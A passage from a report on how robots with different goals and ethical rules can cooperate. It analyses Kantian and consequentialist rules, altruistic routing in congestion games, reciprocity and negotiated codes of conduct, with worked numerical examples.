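|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 2 each | 2 each |
| Kantian and selfish robot | 1.31 for the Kantian, 2.12 for the selfish robot | 1.5 each |
| Two selfish robots | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

With the second version of the test, a Kantian robot never does worse than a selfish robot in the same position, and it does better whenever it meets another Kantian. It does so by giving up its altruism towards selfish robots. This protects an owner whose robots mix with other people's, but someone who owned both robots in a mixed pair would prefer the first version, because the pair would earn a combined 3.43 points instead of 3.

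The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that two Kantians will choose the better outcome. Sloev and Lianos assume this, but two Kantians that each contribute only 1 unit also pass the second test, because neither has any extra to multiply. They could get stuck there, as robots can in the stag hunt. The second assumption is that a Kantian knows which kind of partner it has met, since it contributes 2 units with one kind and 1 with the other. *Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization* finds that Kantians have an advantage over Nash players only if they can identify whom they are playing against. Otherwise, selection favours the Nash players.

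### What a good rule demands when others do not comply

Moral philosophers have debated a more general form of this problem. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Donald Regan (1980) starts with two things people want from a theory that tells them to produce the best results. It should be a good theory for each individual to follow, whatever the others do, and a good theory for everyone to follow together.

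Regan shows that agents can each do the best they can, given what the others do, and still not produce the best result together. In his example, two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence the other's choice. If both press, the result is worth 10 units to the world as a whole. If neither presses, it is worth 6, and if only one presses, it is worth nothing.

Suppose Whiff and Poof both follow the rule "do whatever is best, given what the other does". They comply if both press, but they also comply if neither does, because pressing alone would reduce the result from 6 to 0. So they can share a rule and an objective, comply fully, and still get 4 units less than if both had pressed.

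The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational agents of goodwill who know that the others are also rational and of goodwill would obviously choose the best combination. Regan agrees that what they should do is in some sense obvious, but replies that it does not follow from their rule. His reply is even stronger for robots, because a robot will not do the obvious thing unless someone has programmed it to.

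Under the rule "do what would be best if everyone did it", Whiff should press. This works if Poof also presses, but if Poof doesn't, Whiff's pressing makes the result worth nothing instead of 6.

In Regan's solution, an agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. Whiff and Poof both press their buttons if Poof is cooperating, but if Poof isn't cooperating and doesn't press, Whiff doesn't either. Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if those who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best results open to them as a group. He argues that an adaptable theory can't just specify which act each agent should perform, but must also include a procedure for finding partners.

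Regan's definition of adaptability leaves out the effort of finding partners. That may be reasonable in a theory of ethics, but robots use time and battery charge to find them. Two robots that could clear a doorway with a few coin flips should not spend a minute checking whether they are both cooperative. A robot that cannot communicate can still act on an estimate of how likely the other is to press. With Regan's numbers, pressing has the higher expected value if that probability is above 3/8.

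The best plan may also require members of a group to behave differently from one another. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 4 if exactly one of two agents presses, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. If both must take the same action, they should press and get 3. If both must press with the same probability, the best choice is 0.8, and they would average 3.2. Under a plan where one presses and the other does not, they get 4.

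Regan also shows why a robot should judge its contribution by the difference it makes rather than by its share of the credit. Suppose a joint project worth 50 points needs at least 60 participants, 59 have already joined, and the last robot could earn 1 point by working alone. An equal share of the credit would be 50/60, or about 0.83 points, so a robot that counted only its share would work alone and the project would fail. A robot that counted the difference it makes would value joining at 50 points and join. A designer who gives each robot an equal share of the team's reward could easily create this problem by accident.

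Rule consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The theory has to specify how general that acceptance should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that if everyone accepted the rules and always obeyed them, rules about punishment would be pointless. A set of rules chosen for such a world would be badly incomplete in this one. Similarly, rules designed for a building where every robot gives way might not tell a robot what to do about another robot that blocks the doorway.

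One response is to choose the rules that would have the best results if about 90 per cent of people accepted them. The philosopher Holly Smith pointed out that which rules those are still depends on what the other 10 per cent do. If nine robots in a corridor keep right, it matters whether the tenth keeps right but fails to signal, or keeps left.

Others would choose the rules that would be best to *teach* to everyone, knowing that some people will learn them badly or not at all. For robots, this would mean judging a standard by what happens after it is published, when some manufacturers have misread it and some robots are running last year's version. Teaching also favours simple rules because complicated ones are harder to learn. Copying a complicated rule into a thousand robots takes very little effort, but checking that it works in all of them may take a lot.

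These proposals still need assumptions about how people will behave. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions*, argues that one proposed solution, called "Calculated Rates", only moves the problem of partial acceptance elsewhere. Whoever chooses the rules must make assumptions about who will accept them, who will obey them, and how people will teach and enforce them. A robot designer must make these assumptions too, but can change some of the facts they are about.

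### Certificates and local rules

Loke suggests that a city could run a platform from which robots download "cooperation rules" for the area they work in. Loke also suggests that the city could require robots to be certified as cooperative before they use public spaces, perhaps after something like a driving test. Cars already have standard formats for exchanging safety messages. Loke admits that no test could cover every situation, and how to test such behaviour at all is a hard problem.

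Downloaded rules would be most useful for conventions. A city can tell every robot to keep right and issue the tags that determine which robot goes first through a doorway. Cities could choose different conventions, as long as robots switched rules when they crossed from one city to another.

Certification could raise the share of cooperative robots above the threshold in the stag hunt. If robots can read each other's certificates, certification could help even below that threshold. Suppose only 40 per cent of a city's robots are certified, but those robots cooperate 90 per cent of the time. A robot that pushes the bin only when it meets a certified partner can expect 3.6 points from pushing, compared with 3 from the detour. A readable certificate would also provide much of the information needed for Regan's procedure and the Kantian test. Other robots could not tell from it whether a certified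 robot had broken down since its test.

These measures set a common minimum, so the robots can keep their own goals and most of their own rules. Agreeing on who keeps right would not settle how much each robot's goal counts, and owners who wanted Butler and Egerstedt's guarantee would still have to agree on consistent weights.

Loke leaves open which basic requirements each type of robot should meet. It is also unclear whether the K-question can work when people are involved, because a robot might not be able to work out what it would want them to do. People make up most of the traffic on most walkways, and unlike robots, they can't download the city's cooperation rules.

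## When only some agents are altruistic

Loke's certified robots would share the walkways with uncertified robots and people. Research on road traffic is the best guide to what a few altruists can do in a mixed group, because traffic engineers expect self-driving cars to share the roads with human drivers for years. An altruistic car could take a slower route to leave a crowded road clearer for others. This often shortens the average journey, but in some road networks it has no effect or makes the average longer.

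### Two roads

A *congestion game* is a model in which each traveller chooses a route and the time a road takes depends on how many others choose it. Most of the models here treat traffic as a continuous flow, so a single car has almost no effect on the total. If *x* is the amount of traffic on a road, a selfish driver's cost is simply the travel time, ℓ(x). An altruist also counts the delay that it causes to others:

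altruist's cost = ℓ(x) + x × ℓ′(x)

Here ℓ′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. It is multiplied by *x* because everyone on the road suffers the delay.

Suppose a narrow road and a ring road lead to the same town. The narrow road takes time *x*, where *x* is the share of drivers using it, and the ring road always takes time 1. Selfish drivers all choose the narrow road, since it never takes longer than the ring road. *x* is then 1, so the average journey takes time 1.

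An altruist's cost on the narrow road is *x* + *x* = 2*x*, so it prefers the ring road whenever more than half the drivers are on the narrow one. If a quarter of the drivers are altruistic, they all take the ring road, and the average time is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.8125

If half are altruistic, it is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

An average of 0.75 is the best possible, because *x*² + (1 − *x*) is lowest at *x* = 1/2. If more than half of the agents are altruistic, the extra altruists use the narrow road and the average stays at 0.75.

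A shared rule is unnecessary here. A quarter of the drivers can achieve three quarters of the possible improvement while the rest behave selfishly.

When a quarter of the drivers are altruistic, the altruists give up time by staying on the ring road. Their trip takes 1, just as it did when everyone was selfish, but any of them could switch to the narrow road and arrive in 0.75. By staying, an altruist travels 0.25 longer and saves the other drivers 0.75 in total. This choice follows Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1 to every other driver.

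### When selfish drivers take the space

If the ring road takes only 0.6 and everyone is selfish, 60 per cent of drivers use the narrow road, the other 40 per cent use the ring road, and every journey takes 0.6. An altruist on the narrow road adds the 0.6 of delay it causes others to its own 0.6, which makes 1.2, so it moves to the ring road. The narrow road then becomes slightly quicker, and a selfish driver from the ring road takes the altruist's place.

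Nothing improves until 40 per cent of drivers are altruistic. At that point the ring road has only altruists on it, and no selfish drivers are left to fill the gaps. The average then falls until 70 per cent are altruistic, when it reaches its minimum:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, found the same pattern in a model of a highway where an entrance and an exit are so close together that cars joining and leaving have to cross each other's paths. When the cars driving straight through in the outer lane are all selfish, too many move to the inner lane. Altruistic self-driving cars stay in the outer lane when this reduces the total delay.

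In a numerical example, the total delay stayed constant until about 60 per cent of these cars were altruistic. It then fell, reaching its minimum at about 70 per cent. The lower threshold has the same formula as the share of cars that would stay in the outer lane if everyone were selfish. Below that threshold, each altruist that stays lets a selfish car move over.

Someone who tested this policy with 30 per cent of the cars would conclude that altruism was useless. But the exact percentages apply only to one set of traffic flows, and Wang and colleagues used simulated traffic to fit and check their model of selfish lane choice.

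### How altruism can lengthen the average journey

In the cases so far, altruism has at worst brought no improvement. However, *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that a partly altruistic population can do worse than a wholly selfish one, even with only three roads.

In a simple numerical version of the example, a long road always takes 2, a narrow road takes 2*x*, and a permit road always takes 1. Half the drivers have permits and can use any road. The other half can use only the long road and the narrow road.

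If everyone is selfish, the drivers without permits take the narrow road, which takes 2 × 0.5 = 1. The permit holders take the permit road, which also takes 1.

Now suppose the drivers without permits become altruistic. With half the traffic on the narrow road, an altruist there counts its own travel time, which is 1, plus the delay it causes others, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The total, 2, is the same as for the long road, so the altruists are willing to take the long road. As they leave, the permit holders move onto the narrow road until it is as slow as before.

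| Who is altruistic | Drivers without permits | Permit holders | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Narrow road, 1 | Permit road, 1 | 1 |
| Drivers without permits | Long road, 2 | Narrow road, 1 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | Narrow road, 1 | Permit road, 1 | 1 |

The altruists' journeys take twice as long as before, and nobody benefits, because the permit holders' journeys still take 1. The average journey time was already as low as possible when everyone was selfish, so altruism could not improve it.

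The altruists in the example are indifferent between taking the long road and staying on the narrow one. But if the long road took 1.98 instead of 2, they would all strictly prefer it, and the average would still rise to 1.49.

The altruists go wrong because they treat everyone else's route as fixed. An altruist on the long road could save 1 by returning to the narrow road, but it calculates that this would delay the drivers already there by a total of 1. In fact, a permit holder would respond by going back to the permit road, which is just as quick, and nobody would be worse off.

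Brown measures this kind of harm with the *perversity index*. This is the total travel time of the mixed population divided by the total if everyone were selfish, for the worst network in a given class. An index of 1 means that altruism never does any harm. For roads whose times rise in a straight line with traffic, the index is

1 + the smaller of the altruistic and selfish shares

so it is 1.25 when a quarter or three quarters of the drivers are altruistic, and peaks at 1.5 when half are. It returns to 1 as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. This makes sense because the harm requires both altruists who give up space and selfish drivers who take it.

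When altruists are in the minority, the proof is fairly short. It applies to *series-parallel* networks, in which roads are joined end to end or side by side. Selfish drivers as a group are never worse off in these networks when other drivers become altruistic, so only the altruists can be harmed. If the delay on each road increases linearly with traffic, the quantity an altruist tries to minimize is at most twice the travel time, so altruists travel for at most twice as long as they would if everyone were selfish. With an altruistic share of *a*, the average travel time is therefore at most (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 2 = 1 + *a* times the selfish average.

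The possible harm is greater on roads where delays rise more steeply with traffic. If travel time depends on the *p*th power of traffic, the index can reach 1 + *p*/2. The standard formula for traffic planning uses a fourth power, so altruism could at worst triple the total travel time. These bounds are for the worst possible network, which is different for each altruistic share. On any particular network, the harm could peak at some other share or never occur.

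The title's claim that partial altruism is "worse than complete selfishness" compares two worst cases and does not mean that altruism is usually harmful. On roads where delay rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish drivers take at most 4/3 as long as they would under the best possible arrangement, and the original two-road example reaches that limit. A half-altruistic population can take 3/2 as long as a selfish one.

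### Which assumptions make the difference

In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) reached a much more encouraging result for simple parallel choices. Each player chooses one road or machine from a list that is the same for everyone, and delays rise in a straight line. If a share α of the players are completely altruistic and the rest completely selfish, the total cost is at most

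(4 − 2α) / (3 − α)

times the best possible. This falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half are altruistic, and reaches 1 when everyone is.

Altruists help by limiting overcrowding to roads that only selfish players use. The proof shows that any road with an altruist on it in the equilibrium carries at least as much traffic in a suitable best arrangement.

The two papers' results differ because some of Brown's drivers cannot use every road. If the altruists in the permit example had permits, they would take the permit road when they left the narrow one, and the average would stay at 1. The shape of the network does not explain the difference, because both papers include three roads side by side.

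Hill and Brown (2024) show in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that altruism can reduce congestion in larger networks too. Any increase in the share of altruistic drivers lowers total travel time or leaves it unchanged, provided that altruistic and selfish drivers can use the same routes and that every route the roads physically allow is open.

An example with two stages shows why closing a route matters. Each stage has a narrow road, where the travel time equals the amount of traffic on it, and a wide road, where the travel time is always 1. A bypass around both stages takes 3. Two units of traffic must get through, but drivers who take the wide road in the first stage cannot take it in the second.

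If everyone is selfish, each journey takes 2 and the total is 4. If half the traffic is altruistic, the selfish half takes the narrow road in both stages. The altruists can take the bypass, both narrow roads, or one narrow road and one wide one. Using both narrow roads would take an altruist 2 and delay others by 2, a combined time of 4. Using only one would also take 2 but delay others by 1, a combined time of 3, the same as for the bypass. The altruists can therefore end up on the bypass, and the total rises to 5. These road times reproduce the totals in Hill and Brown's example. If drivers could take both wide roads, the altruists would do so, and the total would stay at 4.

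Altruism can also do harm when every route is open to everyone, if the network has a cross-link between two parallel routes. Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer, occurs in such networks. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, simulated one with an additional direct road from start to finish. With their original road times, total travel time fell overall as the share of altruistic vehicles grew, although it stayed flat in places. When they changed the direct road's time to 18.3 plus the share of traffic on it, total travel time rose with the altruistic share until that share reached about 5 per cent.

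With their road times, a journey takes about 13.89 when everyone is selfish, and an altruist that moves to the direct road adds about 4.41 to its own journey. It expects to save the others 4.89 by leaving the best of the alternative routes. But the selfish drivers then change their routes, so the actual saving is only about 4.38, slightly less than the altruist gave up. Total travel time therefore rises, but by the same calculation the increase is less than 0.1 per cent at worst, compared with 50 per cent in the permit example.

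| Work | Network and delays | Who can use which routes | Effect of altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Separate parallel choices, straight-line delays | Everyone can use all of them | Upper bound falls from 4/3 of the best possible cost to 1 |
| Hill and Brown | Series-parallel, delays rise with powers of traffic | Everyone can use every route, and none is closed | Total time never rises |
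| Brown | Series-parallel, delays rise ever more steeply or in a straight line | Altruists and selfish drivers can have different routes | Total time can rise, by up to half with straight-line delays |
| Yi and Wei's example | Cross-link, straight-line delays | Everyone can use every route | Total time can rise or fall |

Yi and Wei also identify a case where altruists make no difference. If delays on every road rise with the same power of traffic, and every route takes the same time when empty, altruists and selfish drivers rank the routes in the same order. The two groups then produce the same traffic, however complicated the network is.

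### Fleets that predict how others will respond

Coordination alone is not enough to avoid these mistakes. Yi and Wei prove that a central controller directing all the altruistic vehicles can reach only the same equilibria as altruists choosing for themselves, provided that delays never level off as traffic grows. Like the individual altruists, the controller treats the selfish drivers' routes as fixed.

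A controller that moves first and predicts the response can do better. In the permit example, it would predict that the permit holders were about to take the narrow road and would keep its own vehicles there. If its predictions are correct, it should never do worse than a selfish fleet, because it can always send its vehicles where selfish ones would have gone. Wang and colleagues give their altruistic cars this foresight, which explains why the total delay stays flat at first but never rises.

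Researchers also disagree about what an altruistic fleet should try to achieve. In *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025), an altruistic fleet minimises human drivers' travel time and ignores its own. This would be wasteful on the original two roads if three quarters of the vehicles belonged to the fleet. Every fleet vehicle would take the ring road to keep the narrow one clear for the remaining quarter, and the average travel time would be 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8125. If the fleet counted its own time too, the average would be 0.75. Headleand's altruists, which also ignored their own welfare, had a similar problem.

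Some people can also be worse off even when the average improves. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) simulated vehicles that learned their routes by trial and error. Altruistic vehicles used some of the less attractive routes, and some human drivers moved to a route that had become quicker. But in every case tested, including the altruistic one, human drivers in some parts of the network had longer journeys.

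These studies examine traffic across whole networks or lanes, while earlier research often looked at how individual vehicles interact. Yi and Wei cite *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, by Toghi and colleagues (2022), among work suggesting that social preferences can make encounters between human and autonomous vehicles safer and more efficient. But better behaviour in a single encounter does not guarantee a better result once everyone has adjusted their routes.

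### Harm without roads

The same problem can arise outside routing. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study large populations whose members meet at random and either cooperate or defect. Altruists choose whichever action raises the population's average payoff. The researchers prove that altruists can make the population worse off only if the average payoff is a convex function of the share who cooperate, meaning each extra cooperator adds more than the one before.

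In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. When a share *u* of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

18u² − 17u + 20

If everyone defects, the average is 20. If half the population is altruistic and cooperates, the altruists average 11 and the defectors 21, so the overall average is 16. The altruists have no reason to stop cooperating, because once more than about 47 per cent cooperate, each additional cooperator raises the overall average. That average returns to 20 only when about 94 per cent cooperate.

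The altruists could also all defect, which would keep the average at 20. If they made up less than 47 per cent of the population, they would have to defect, because each act of cooperation would lower the average. The harm therefore appears only when at least 47 per cent of the population is altruistic.

The charger example at the start of this report does not have this problem, because each helpful act adds 0.75 to the total whatever the other robots do. Pushing the fallen bin is more like Hill and colleagues' example, because a robot that pushes alone wastes its time.

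### Corridors and chargers

The same problem could arise if the roads in the permit example were charging stations. Suppose an old robot and a new robot can both use a shared charger, but only the new one fits the fast charger next to it. If the old robot is altruistic, it might leave for a distant charger, and the selfish new robot might take its place even though the fast charger was free. A robot deciding whether to give way therefore needs to know which robot is likely to take its place and what other options that robot has, which it could not learn from the red and blue lamps on Headleand's Vessels.

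Robots in a building are likely to have the unequal access that makes this harm possible. A heavy robot might be unable to use a lift, and a contractor's robot might not be allowed into a ward. A designer could reduce the risk by giving altruistic robots access to every route and charger that selfish ones can use. According to Hill and Brown's result, the designer should also avoid prohibiting routes that combine particular corridors, even if each corridor is open individually.

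Groups of robots are far smaller than the traffic in most of these models. The original two-road example works just as well with four robots. One altruist lowers the average to 0.8125, and two lower it to 0.75. But with few robots and more complicated routes, even an entirely altruistic group can get stuck on routes that aren't the best for the group.

Chen and colleagues give an example that would fit three robots sharing three junctions and three loading bays. Each robot can do its job using one junction and one bay, or two junctions and one bay. With fully altruistic robots, each robot's cost is 2 at a junction and 1 at a bay, multiplied by the number of robots using it. The total cost is 9 if all three take their shorter routes and 27 if all take their longer ones. If one robot switches from the longer route to the shorter, it gets in the way of the other two and the total stays at 27,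 so no robot has a reason to switch alone. The total would fall to 21 if two switched together and to 9 if all three did.

In general games of this kind, altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse. When delays increase linearly with traffic, the worst-case total delay rises from 2.5 times the lowest possible total for selfish players to 3 times for fully altruistic ones. An altruist is less willing than a selfish player to switch routes to save itself time if this delays others, so the group can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. The best equilibrium does improve, so altruistic robots need a way to find it, such as changing routes together.

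Altruistic robots also still need a way to decide who goes where. Suppose ten robots each choose one of ten identical chargers at random, and each robot's delay equals the number of robots at its charger. The expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each robot had its own charger. Chen and colleagues prove that random choice is an equilibrium however altruistic the robots are, because no robot can reduce the expected total by changing only its own choice. Numbered tags, like those at the doorway, would solve the problem even if all ten robots were selfish.

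The traffic results also assume that everyone has reached an equilibrium. Commuters who make the same journey every day may get close to one, but robots whose jobs change every few minutes may not. An altruistic robot also has to estimate how much delay it causes, which is harder when a corridor is clear one minute and blocked the next. Average travel time is a poor measure if one long delay drains a robot's battery.

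If robots have different owners, a building manager could charge each owner for the delay their robot causes. A selfish robot that counted this charge as a cost would choose the same routes as an altruist. But Brown points out that the harm from partial altruism can also arise with road tolls, because drivers who ignore the toll behave like the selfish drivers in his model. A manager who could charge only some owners might therefore make the corridors slower.

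## Robots that follow different rules

A building manager who can charge only some owners for the delays their robots cause needs another way to get the robots to help one another. Several methods could work between robots with different goals and ethical rules. A robot can help only those that help it, or negotiate terms with other robots. It can also help a robot whose goal it doesn't know by leaving that robot as many options as possible. The robots still need to share something, but a record of past favours can be enough.

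### Remembering who helped

*Reciprocity* means helping others on the condition that they help in return. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested it by inviting researchers to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. As Philipps (1994) recounts in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, the simplest program, *tit for tat*, won both this tournament and a second one. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

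A robot that helps another at the charger loses 0.25, and the other gains 1. Two tit-for-tat robots therefore gain 0.75 each per day. A tit-for-tat robot that shares the charger with a selfish one loses 0.25 on the first day and nothing after that.

Even a selfish owner might want tit for tat if the robots meet often enough. A robot that refuses to help a tit-for-tat partner saves *c* today, but the partner will refuse it help worth *b* the next time they meet. If the chance of another meeting is *w*, helping pays when

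wb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with *w*, the chance of meeting again, in place of relatedness. At the charger, *w* has to be above 0.25, and two robots that share the charger every day easily meet that. Two delivery robots that pass on a city pavement might have a 1 in 100 chance of meeting again, so a favour would have to give the receiver more than 100 times what the giver loses.

Tit for tat also works badly after an accident. Suppose a blocked corridor stops robot A from leaving the charger when B needs it. B refuses the next day, while A helps because B helped last time. They then take turns refusing, and each gains an average of 0.375 a day, half of what they gained before. A rule that overlooks a single refusal would avoid this, but a selfish robot could take advantage of it.

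The Harvey Mudd group's controllers for robots with different owners make reciprocity more gradual. Robots offer tasks to one another by auction, and a robot becomes more willing to take on a partner's tasks as their relationship grows. In the *one-to-one* version, each robot has a separate relationship with every other robot. The group proved, for a simplified model, that relationships between willing robots grow and that a robot is protected from a selfish partner. In simulations, the robots' own burdens, such as travel distance, also fell.

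One-to-one relationships fail when a robot can't return a favour. Suppose a robot with an arm clears boxes out of a small courier's way. The courier has no arm, so it can't reciprocate, and the relationship never grows. But the courier might carry parcels for a third robot, which might help the one with the arm. The *one-to-many* controller allows for this by letting a robot build a relationship with the whole community. It did about as well as one-to-one on most problems and much better when help could go in only one direction. A third controller, *one-to-mixed*, combines the two.

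A relationship with a whole community is easier to abuse. If a robot judged others only by their community's average record, one selfish robot among ten could keep receiving help because the other nine had been helpful. The developers say that their controller limits the damage from selfish robots, but reciprocity of any kind depends on keeping records. In one-to-one relationships, robots have to recognise one another, remember who helped and agree on what counts as a favour, but they don't need the same goals or even the same reason for helping.

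### Why reciprocity rarely evolves

Engineers can program robots to reciprocate, but robots are unlikely to evolve reciprocity. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) put pairs of simulated robots in an arena with food. Occasionally a robot got stuck and turned blue. It could eventually free itself, but did so five times faster if its partner stayed within a centimetre. The partner lost feeding time while it helped.

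The first robots had no memory. The researchers measured how often a robot would help by chance by making its stuck partner invisible. After 500 generations, the best robots from populations paired with clones helped about four times as often as chance. The best robots from populations with unrelated partners helped only about 15 per cent as often as chance. These robots had evolved to avoid a stuck robot, because a robot that bumped into one had trouble getting away.

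André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an extra input that recorded how often their partner had helped them when they were stuck. Partners stayed together for a whole trial, so the robots didn't need to recognise individuals. Reciprocity did not evolve in any of the ten populations over 2,000 generations.

Perhaps the robots' neural networks were too simple for reciprocity, or reciprocity brought no benefit in this arena. To find out, the researchers bred a *Reciprocator* by rewarding robots for helping when the memory input was high and penalising them for helping when it was low. They also bred a *Helper*, which always helped, and a *Selfish* robot, which almost never did. The table shows each robot's average payoff from gathering food.

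| Robot | With a Selfish partner | With a Helper | With a Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

The network could produce reciprocity, which was useful against selfish partners. When paired with a Selfish robot, a Reciprocator gets only 5 points less than a Selfish robot would, while a Helper gets 20 less. The Selfish partner gains 53 points from a Helper but only 8 from a Reciprocator.

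Reciprocators still need company. If a share *p* of the population are Reciprocators and the rest are Selfish, Reciprocators do better when

147(1 − p) + 173p > 152(1 − p) + 160p

which works out at *p* > 5/18, or about 0.28. (André and Nolfi give 0.27, presumably from unrounded payoffs.) When they added an average of one Reciprocator per generation to populations of 100, reciprocity took hold in all 15 runs.

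Conditional helping has no advantage until over a quarter of the population does it well, and it never got that far without outside help because a working Reciprocator is so different from a Selfish robot. The researchers bred 62 more reciprocating robots, this time favouring those that resembled the Selfish one. They differed from it in 25 places in the neural network on average, and the closest differed in 15. Evolution would have to make those changes gradually, and robots with only some of them did badly. Some were so drawn to their partners that they neglected to eat, while others ran into them and couldn't get loose. Selection improves a clumsy new ability only if the clumsy version already has some advantage, which conditional helping lacks while it is rare or done badly.

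Reciprocity also failed to evolve from two starting conditions meant to favor it. Populations that began as Helpers stopped helping before any of them learned to help selectively. In other populations, robots first evolved with a clone as their partner half the time, which was meant to lead them to use past help to tell clones from strangers. But the robots all ended up helping to a similar degree, so past help did not reveal which partners were clones. André thinks reciprocity is more likely to evolve where some cooperation already benefits the cooperator, and does so more when the partner cooperates too, but the experiments did not test this.

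A designer can skip the clumsy stages by installing a finished Reciprocator. The finding is more of a concern for an owner who hopes that robots will discover reciprocity as they adapt to one another.

The payoffs also suggest a weakness in the finished version. Two Selfish robots get 152 each, two Reciprocators get 173, and two Helpers get 198, so Reciprocators achieve less than half of the possible improvement. This is probably because a stuck robot that frees itself before its partner arrives records the event as a time when no help came. It then becomes less helpful, which gives its partner less reason to help in return. Bad luck would gradually reduce cooperation, much as a blocked corridor does with tit for tat.

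### Reading a partner's rule

Robots that meet only once can't use a memory of past help, but they could still cooperate selectively if they could read each other's rules. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a *conditional cooperator*, which cooperates with anyone that will cooperate with it. Peter Danielson, also a philosopher, tested such rules as computer programs in his book *Artificial Morality* (1992). His players meet once, and each knows the other's rule. The book's publisher describes his "moral robots" as doing better than amoral competitors in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. According to Philipps, Danielson does not count tit for tat as moral, because it is selfishness with an eye on the future.

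Danielson found that Gauthier's rule gives no reason to cooperate with a player that would cooperate whatever you did. His *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only with players that would not cooperate unless it did, and exploits everyone else it can. Philipps compares two merchants. The conditional cooperator always charges a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer haggles. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster.

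Applied to a single day at the charger, the four rules give each robot in the left-hand column these gains:

| Robot | Always helps | Conditional | Reciprocal | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reciprocal | 1 | 0.75 | Undecided | 0 |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The undecided entry is the one where two reciprocal cooperators meet. Neither can safely offer to help first, because each is ready to exploit a partner that helps unconditionally. Philipps suggests that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't settle what they should do.

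That default determines which rule does better. If all four kinds are equally common, a conditional cooperator averages about 0.56. A reciprocal cooperator averages about 0.44 if it gets nothing from its own kind, and about 0.63 with Philipps's default. This lead comes entirely from exploiting robots that always help. Without them, conditional and reciprocal cooperators would both average 0.5.

Danielson defends exploiting robots that always help by pointing to the effect on the population. Selfish robots benefit from these helpers, so a conditional cooperator that supports the helpers also helps selfish robots survive. Philipps repeats Gauthier's comparison with a farmer who kills rabbits to starve foxes, and thinks the argument fails if the rabbits are people. Robots don't have the moral claims that people do, but the owner of a robot that always gives way would have good reason to object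 to a rule that exploits it to discourage selfish robots.

Conditional rules can also be dangerous at a doorway, where the worst outcome is for both robots to go. This makes the game Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A robot that refuses to yield because the other one refuses will collide with it. Philipps compares this with a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car coming. The successful strategy in Chicken is to act like a bully, pushing past those that yield and yielding to those that don't. If a company announced that its robots never stop, they would get through every doorway first, but they would lose this advantage once another company made the same announcement.

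Robots can read each other's rules only if they publish them in a form that others can check, and a robot could easily display one rule and run another. The number of possible rules also grows quickly. There are two ways to act without looking at the partner, four rules that respond to the partner's action, 16 that respond to which of those four rules the partner follows, and 65,536 at the next level.

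In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Artificial Morality*, Danielson describes how the field's aim changed. Early researchers, including Danielson, expected ethics to achieve cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, which is impossible according to standard game theory. Later researchers paid more attention to repeated games, where infinitely many strategies, including tit for tat, are equilibria, so the harder task is to choose one.

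### Agreeing on a code of conduct

Robots could make that choice by bargaining. *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) considers places such as a care home, where robots from several makers might follow different moral theories. A designer would have to foresee every combination of robots. Even if each robot behaved well by its own standards, the combined result might be unacceptable.

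One alternative is to let software agents work out a *code of conduct*, meaning a set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions, before deployment. The agents play different games with one another, perhaps 100 rounds of one followed by 100 rounds of another. The games vary because an ethical standard should hold in more than one kind of situation. Agents adjust their strategies as they play, and the more successful ones survive.

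In Nallur and Collier's version of this familiar evolutionary set-up, agents can also simulate the consequences of possible actions, recognise one another from game to game, and propose rules for given situations, which others accept or reject. A rule that lasts through repeated games becomes part of the code, and the rules most agents end up with count as that society's ethics. The researchers expect several codes to emerge, as they have among human societies.

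The robots can agree on a rule for different reasons. Suppose the pharmacy's delivery robot always keeps its promises, while the cleaning robot weighs costs and benefits. Both could accept the rule "if you have more than half a battery and the other robot is nearly empty, leave the charger". They need a shared way to state proposals, a shared procedure for accepting them and the same definition of "nearly empty".

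However, the terms depend on how much each robot needs the other. Suppose the delivery robot needs the charger every day but the cleaning robot, which also has its own dock, needs it only every other day.

| Agreement | Delivery robot's daily gain | Cleaning robot's daily gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help whenever the other needs it | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| Help once for each time the other helps | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
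| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

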